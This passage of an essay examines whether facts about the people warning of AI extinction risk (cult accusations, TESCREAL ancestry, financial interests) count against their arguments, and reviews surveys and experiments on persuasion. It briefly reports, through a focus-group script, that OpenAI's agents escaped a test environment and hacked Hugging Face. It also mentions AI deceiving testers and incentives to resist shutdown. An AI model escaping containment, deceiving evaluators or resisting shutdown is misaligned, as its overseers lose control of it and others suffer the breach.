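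The replies show that work on present harms has continued, but not that it is as large as it would have been without concern about extinction. Suppose foundations used to spend $20 million a year on problems such as biased algorithms, and now spend $30 million on those and $70 million on extinction risk. If nobody had worried about extinction, work on bias might have received $60 million, or it might have stayed at $20 million because the new donors would have given to malaria research instead. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show which would have happened, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

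How much the two causes compete also depends on the kind of work. Doctorow argued about this publicly with Bengio in Montreal in April 2026. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to build safe AI as an international public good, open to inspection. Doctorow doesn't believe in the danger that worries Bengio, but he wants public alternatives to software that a few American companies control, and he offered to work together on those first. A law that lets employees report dangerous products could also help reduce both fraud and the risk of extinction. But research on whether a superintelligence might deceive its testers doesn't help workers who have been replaced by chatbots.

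## When do facts about the speakers count against an argument?

A machine more capable than any human would be no safer if the harshest critics were right about everyone who warns about AI, and the rationalists were a cult, the executives only wanted to sell software, and the researchers only wanted to keep their grants.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from rather than because of the evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but other chemists tested the idea and it was right. Attacking the person who makes a claim, called an *ad hominem* argument (Latin for "to the person"), is a similar mistake. A doctor who smokes forty cigarettes a day may be a hypocrite when she warns you that smoking causes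 cancer, but her smoking doesn't make the warning false.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The two-premise version of the AI risk case (AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity) is therefore valid no matter who makes it. In MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, Graves imagines one clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says that 2 + 2 = 5. You can mock both for being clowns, but you can derive 0 = 1 only from the second clown's claim. Graves concludes that a useful objection has to work better against false claims than against true ones.

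A valid argument can have false premises, and most people can't check the premises about AI, so they have to rely on other people's word, as they do with medicines and bridges. When someone's word is your only reason to believe a claim, facts about that person matter. Suppose a tipster tells you that a horse will win, and you then learn that he drew its name out of a hat. You can stop believing him without committing a fallacy. You have lost a reason to think the horse will win, but you have no new evidence that it will lose.

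### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

When two experts disagree, a novice can rarely work out who is right, because that takes the training the novice lacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests five kinds of evidence that could help the novice choose:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what qualified people think of their competence, including their degrees and other credentials
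4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

**Arguments.** A novice who can't follow the technical points may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more, though he warns that a polished debater can look better informed than she is. Pinker made a similar complaint when he turned down Alexander's challenge, writing that public debates "select for zingers and gotchas". Alexander then answered Pinker's four main arguments in writing, and Pinker published a reply that takes nearly an hour to read. Neither man avoids the other's arguments, so this test doesn't show which of them knows more.

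Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, and you initially give the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. When you learn that he believes the claim, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Learning that a thousand followers agree doesn't change the odds further, because they would have agreed with him anyway. If a second, equally reliable expert had independently reached the same belief, the odds would double again to 4 to 9, or about 31%.

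Goldman proves that even someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds no evidence, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Someone who looks hard for holes in the guru's reasons and then agrees does add some.

The cult charge, if true, would do the most damage to arguments that rely on how many people worry about AI. If they had all copied Eliezer Yudkowsky without checking, their agreement would add no evidence beyond his own opinion. Katja Grace clearly didn't, since she looked for holes in the arguments and published the ones she found. Alexander notes that the 1,580 AI researchers in her group's 2024 survey were mostly academics with no company affiliation, and that 72% of them wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. They are unlikely to all follow the same leader, but they read many of the same papers, and nobody knows how many had thought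 the question through. Sceptics copy one another too, and retelling Cegłowski's story about Stephen Hawking's cat doesn't make it better evidence.

Turing Award winners have taken both sides on AI risk, so prizes are little help in deciding who is right. People also disagree about which credentials count. Yampolskiy thinks most AI researchers are the wrong experts to ask, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. He compares them to experts on cement, who needn't know where a building's emergency exits should go. That is fair, but many people go into AI safety because they are already worried, so polling only safety researchers would bias the results toward concern.

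**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might choose to study drugs they expect to do well. Even so, a novice should be wary when an AI company says its product is safe, and when a safety charity says the danger is urgent and it needs donations. People who speak against their own interests, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, deserve more trust in this respect.

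Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because novices can check them afterwards. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, even though hardly anyone could have predicted it a century ahead. Alexander has a better track record than Pinker on how fast AI would improve. He lists sceptical remarks that Pinker made from 2019 onwards. In 2023, for example, Pinker observed that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

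Pinker answers with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. Its authors called 2027 the single most likely year when they published it, and in late November 2026 Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median estimates were later. In the scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so novices will soon be able to check that part. However, someone who is good at predicting how well AI will do at mathematics may still be bad at predicting whether it will attack anyone, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

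Other philosophers doubt that novices can learn much from such evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement by assessing the experts. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases as novices. If Mizrahi is right, we should give less weight to both Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Yann LeCun's reassurances. That would leave us very uncertain about the danger, which is not a good reason to think it is small.

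### People in robes

Cegłowski thinks we can sometimes dismiss a clever argument without refuting it. In a talk published on Idle Words, he imagines that people in funny robes and beads come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years and humanity must prepare. You question them for an hour, and they have a convincing answer to everything. If you judge their arguments on the merits, which he calls the inside view, you should join them. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you close the door.

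He admits to being very easy to persuade. In his twenties he used to listen to a late-night radio show about the paranormal while driving home through the Vermont woods, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He was delighted to find Scott Alexander's essay on "epistemic learned helplessness". As a young man Alexander had read alternative histories by cranks and found each one convincing, until he read the rebuttal and found that convincing too. But the histories contradicted one another. At most one of ten conflicting accounts can be right, so a reader who believes each in turn is wrong at least nine times out of ten. Alexander concluded that he shouldn't trust his own feeling of being convinced.

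People who are easy to out-argue are sensible not to act on an argument just because it convinces them, since otherwise they would give their savings to the first persuasive person who asked. But this is only a reason not to act on the argument, which is weaker than a reason to think its conclusion false. The same caution applies to arguments against AI risk, so someone who can't trust their feeling that Nick Bostrom is right also can't trust their feeling that Cegłowski has refuted him.

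Graves accepts that weirdness is evidence, but thinks it stops mattering much once you have heard the arguments. Similarly, a chess player's reputation is a useful guide to her strength until you have watched her play, provided you understand chess well enough to judge her moves. Cegłowski is worried about people who can't judge the arguments for themselves, and Graves's answer doesn't help them.

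Graves has a better reply, which is that the outside view also dismisses people who turn out to be right. The agronomist Norman Borlaug bred high-yielding wheat that people often credit with saving a billion lives. If he had predicted this as a young man, anyone taking the outside view would have laughed at him. Cegłowski could answer that for every Borlaug there are thousands of cranks, so laughing is nearly always correct. But it also matters how bad the rule's rare errors are. Someone who ignores a smoke alarm that gives nine false alarms for every fire will be right nine times out of ten, but will eventually die in a fire.

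Cegłowski's talk opens with an apocalyptic worry that people checked. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone wondered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has equally good laws for minds, so the inside view is less decisive for AI than it was for the bomb, and indirect evidence, including evidence about the speakers, carries more weight than it would in physics.

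### How much should belief fall?

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alarming claims are true, so each starts with a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that groups with cult-like features make half of the 900 false claims (450) and 30% of the true ones (30). Learning that a claim comes from such a group then lowers its chance of being true from 10% to 30 out of 480, or 6.25%.

The answer depends on how common these features are among people whose alarming claims are true:

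| Chance of cult-like features if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after learning of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 5% | 50% | about 1% |

To find out whether cult-like traits make a movement's warnings less likely to be true, researchers would have to collect past movements that warned of disasters, score each on a checklist like Lifton's without knowing how its prediction turned out, and then compare the accurate ones with the rest. Failed prophets are easy to find, but nobody would be left to study a movement that correctly predicted human extinction. Researchers would have to use warnings about smaller dangers, such as asbestos or the hole in the ozone layer, and the results might not apply to extinction. Historians also tend to describe people as scientists if their warnings proved right and as cranks if they proved wrong, even if they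 behaved alike.

The bottom row seems hard to justify. People who think a catastrophe is coming will feel urgency, seek out others who agree and ask for money, whether or not they are right. Some features of a group are more informative than others. A group that sings in the dark could easily be right about AI, but one that punishes members for disagreeing is more suspect, because its mistakes will last longer. The rationalists sing in the dark a lot but, on the whole, do little to punish disagreement.

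The same fact is also easy to count several times. Cegłowski's outside arguments include separate ones about grandiosity, megalomania, religion and "comic book ethics", in which a few heroes must save the world. These overlap a great deal, because people who believe everything is at stake tend to sound grandiose, religious and heroic at once. In the middle row of the table, the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.6. Counting it once lowers belief from 10% to 6.25%, but counting it four times under four names lowers belief to 1.4%.

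Goldman's point about followers applies here too. Once you know that people think they are saving the world, learning that they also have a hero complex should change your mind only if a group that was wrong would still be more likely to have one. People who worry about AI risk can make the same mistake in the other direction. Yampolskiy cites several open letters as evidence of a consensus about AI risk, but someone who signed one letter is likely to sign the next.

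### TESCREAL and eugenics

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published a paper on the movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The extropians, a group of transhumanists who organised in the late 1980s, ran a mailing list on which both Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic ideals still shape the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that people who already face discrimination suffer most from it.

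Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that the account takes philosophers' thought experiments too literally. Most ethicists ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Rationalists and effective altruists do act on some of theirs, and the article concedes that this is the source of the danger. But it says Torres has found little evidence that they act on the most extreme ones. This defends their behaviour well, but it doesn't dispute where their ideas came from.

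Suppose Gebru and Torres are right that the ideas behind AI risk arguments descend from eugenics. That would not make the arguments false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to study racial discrimination. The Nazi government ran one of the first big campaigns against smoking, and smoking does cause lung cancer. An ugly history is a reason to check whether an idea still contains the old prejudice. In the AI risk case, the most likely place to find it is the picture of intelligence as a single scale with superior minds at the top. The argument doesn't need that picture, because it can refer to specific abilities such as hacking and persuasion instead.

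Facts about the speakers may also matter when assessing the value judgement that losing the future to AI would be a catastrophe. People who care mainly about trillions of future digital minds do get some of their values from transhumanism, but simply not wanting a machine to kill your children doesn't come from transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres trace the people racing to build superintelligence and the people terrified of it to the same intellectual ancestry, so that ancestry can't be used to decide which group is right. It also leaves out some early warnings. In 1960, long before the extropians, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want.

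Their paper also makes an argument unrelated to ancestry. Engineers test a product against its intended job, so they can't test a system that is meant to do everything. This is a good objection to building such systems and another reason to worry about them.

### Sex, salaries and denial

In September 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or "boosting" other people who said, that people fear AI only because they are male and that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker apologised for any offence but rejected the accusation. He wrote that he had never called Alexander names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander noted the denial in his open letter but still called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

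Pinker is right that calling a scenario preposterous isn't a personal attack. But Alexander's accusation also covered sharing what others wrote, and someone who mostly contributes arguments can still share an occasional jibe.

Jibes that people who worry about AI are male or have several partners are not good evidence about AI. Researchers who study attitudes to risk have generally found that men worry less than women about technological dangers, so being male is a poor explanation for worrying too much. There is also no obvious reason why people with several partners would be worse at judging what a machine will do. But if a leader slept with his followers and they became afraid to contradict him, their agreement would count for less.

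Other critics use facts about the speakers to argue about who should have power, rather than whether the arguments are true. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, sums up the case as "These people shouldn't make policy". The accusation in the title goes well beyond the evidence about the community. Gyges also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who makes the same accusation but takes what Yudkowsky says about AI "quite seriously". Those two opinions are consistent, because a person's warning can deserve attention even if that person shouldn't make policy.

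Duncan argues more carefully that the community's history matters now because its alumni are asking the public to trust them. That seems right, because someone who wants authority over others has to answer questions about their conduct that someone who only offers an argument does not.

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares AI with drones. Experienced aviation engineers studied how drones might hit passenger jets or fall on people. Greenwood asks us to imagine that governments had instead paid oddball bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into us. Boring regulators do have many advantages, but the comparison works only if the danger from AI is as far-fetched as the dogs. If the dogs were real, the engineers would want to consult the people who had studied them, however odd those people were.

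People who worry about AI risk also explain why their opponents disagree instead of answering their arguments. Yampolskiy likens scepticism about AI risk to climate denial and offers several reasons for it, such as that sceptics may be too optimistic or may feel that a superior machine would threaten their self-worth. He applies to people who work in AI Upton Sinclair's line that a man will struggle to grasp something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". He is more courteous than many on the other side, since he calls sceptics very smart, ethical people, while the remarks he collects from them include insults such as "AI weenies". But he still explains why they are wrong before showing that they are. C. S. Lewis mocked this habit in the 1940s and named it "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy who hears his mother tell his father "you say that because you are a man" and win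 the argument.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, looks at financial interests instead. After Coxon resigned, many accounts on X claimed that the warnings were a paid influence campaign, and Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to promote that claim. This is useful to know, just as it is useful to know who sponsored a drug trial. A hundred accounts repeating one lobbyist's message count as one source. Johnston also grants that many well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI, and says that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Sinclair's line applies to these groups too, because a researcher whose job is to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it hard to accept that there isn't going to be one.

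## Do the replies change people's minds?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether replies to these three objections persuade the people who raise them. Researchers have tested more general arguments for AI risk, most recently in 2026. In the studies that asked people for a probability before and after the arguments, most people gave the same answer both times.

### Recent experiments

In March 2026 MIRI's Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about half an hour, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 people gave just before and just after the event. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction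 or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
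| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments are good and everyone else had already taken them into account, or because newcomers are easily swayed by a confident speaker. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The fall among experts comes from two people.

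Later that year the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July the groups heard that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible.

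This is the closest anyone has come to testing an answer to people who think the warnings are a sales pitch. Outsiders can investigate a break-in instead of relying on an executive's word. But the break-in may not explain the whole effect, because the firm changed other parts of the script too. For example, the August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

Campaigners may do better to talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes.

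Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and the ranking is useful for that. But we can't infer from it whether anyone's beliefs changed, because someone might think extinction quite likely and still prefer to sign a petition about jobs.

### Chatbots that answer objections

A reply to somebody's own objection might work better than a general message. The best evidence for this comes from a different subject: *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI system. When the system offered relevant facts and counterarguments, belief in the theories fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, even when it had not been told to persuade. Warning people that the system would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the system to persuade without evidence or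 reasoned counterarguments.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to answer the cult charge with evidence. It is less relevant to someone who thinks a superior machine deserves to replace us, because that disagreement is mainly about values.

People may also be easier to persuade in an experiment than in everyday life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with a chatbot moved people's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 64th percentile. But when chatbots worked persuasion into people's ordinary conversations over eight weeks, their opinions changed little.

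Campaigners have built a chatbot to answer doubts about AI risk. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a LessWrong post, invites readers to tell the chatbot why they don't expect AI to kill everyone. Users can rate how much it changed their minds, but its maker admits that people who leave a rating may not be typical.

One reader told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, which is already a good reason to stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince them that the sixth was loaded too. Another reader wondered whether a chatbot would be just as good at convincing people that AI is safe. If so, its success rate would be evidence of its skill at arguing rather than of the danger.

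### Grace and Young's survey

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed about 500 Americans one short argument each. They asked them before and after reading it how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

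About 100 people moved up and about 75 moved down. If each of them had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. So we can't be sure that the arguments had any overall effect.

The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about familiar processes getting out of control, such as people using AI for harmful purposes, AI making catastrophic technologies easier to build, and events moving too fast. Arguments about powerful machines with their own goals, which are the core of the AI risk case, were less persuasive.

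The appeal to expert opinion did worst. One commenter suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%. The average person in the survey had said 24%, so many people would have found the experts' figure reassuring. This matters for the cult charge because people often answer it by pointing out how many AI researchers are worried.

Grace and Young also included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third for how "compelling" people found it, but was among the worst at raising their estimates of extinction risk. Grace took this ranking as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gave an explanation more charitable to the public, which was that the argument is compelling but isn't an argument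 for extinction.

In an earlier round with 40 people, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. After reading these, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. An advocate and a sceptic could therefore move people in opposite directions with almost the same text, and neither result would be evidence of who was right. Grace calls the project "small and scrappy".

Advocates sometimes report much larger effects. In a pilot by the campaigner Noah Wilson, 79% of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. The material, participants and method all differed from Grace and Young's. People asked whether something has made them more concerned may say yes to be polite. Asking them for a number before and after gives them less of a hint about which answer is wanted.

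### Do experts disagree because they haven't heard the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. About 10% of those invited took part. Among the respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 42% that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, 37% that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Yet 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must think both that people generally overstate these risks and that researchers should be concerned about them.

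Many of the experts didn't know the standard arguments. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Experts who knew more were also more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

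The evidence for this is thin. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. Roughly ten of the 111 experts were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and tend to be worried already. People who become worried for other reasons may also then read the literature. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that their concern comes from knowing less.

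Field also gave each expert a short passage to read, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 experts remained at that stage, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks working out why they disagreed. The groups stayed far apart, with the worried group putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics putting it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information can't be the cause of the disagreement, since so much exposure to the other side's views would then have moved people further. Kestin and Soares' results support the same conclusion. Before the Harvard event, attendees who knew the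 arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't, though nearly all of them were interested enough in the subject to spend an evening on it.

### How common are the three objections?

In 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and asked them to explain their answers. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed.

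| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 1.6% of everyone in the survey gave the reason closest to "intelligence isn't real", which was that AI isn't capable of causing harm. Most of them seem to have meant that computers aren't intelligent or conscious, not that the word "intelligent" is meaningless. None of the themes was that AI deserves to rule or that people who worry are a cult.

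People may hold those views without offering them as reasons. For example, many young voters accepted rule by AI when Rasmussen asked about it directly. Suspicion of the people giving the warnings may also have grown since 2023, especially after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

AI researchers didn't often raise the three objections either, at least in 2022. That February and March, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates asked them about the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down.

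The researchers were split on both the argument about designers' intentions and the one about shutdown. Those who rejected the first often said that the problem would be solved in the normal course of development, that humans have conflicting goals too, or that companies would test their systems before releasing them. Those who rejected the second mostly said that designers wouldn't give a system an incentive to avoid shutdown, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

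About 22% thought that AI with broadly human abilities would never arrive, usually because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. Doubting that it will arrive is different from finding the idea meaningless, and the doubt was more natural before ChatGPT came out later that year. Gates's questions also invited technical answers, and few people would tell a polite interviewer that they see concern about AI as a sign of a cult.

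Some researchers changed their minds during their interviews. Of the 30 who said at some point that such AI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to most of the participants, and nearly all replied. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

Gates didn't ask the researchers which way their beliefs had changed. Those who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it, so the 51% who reported one can't all have been persuaded. During the interviews, 13 researchers had said they might be interested in working on long-term AI safety. Eleven of them answered the follow-up question about new actions, and none had taken any.
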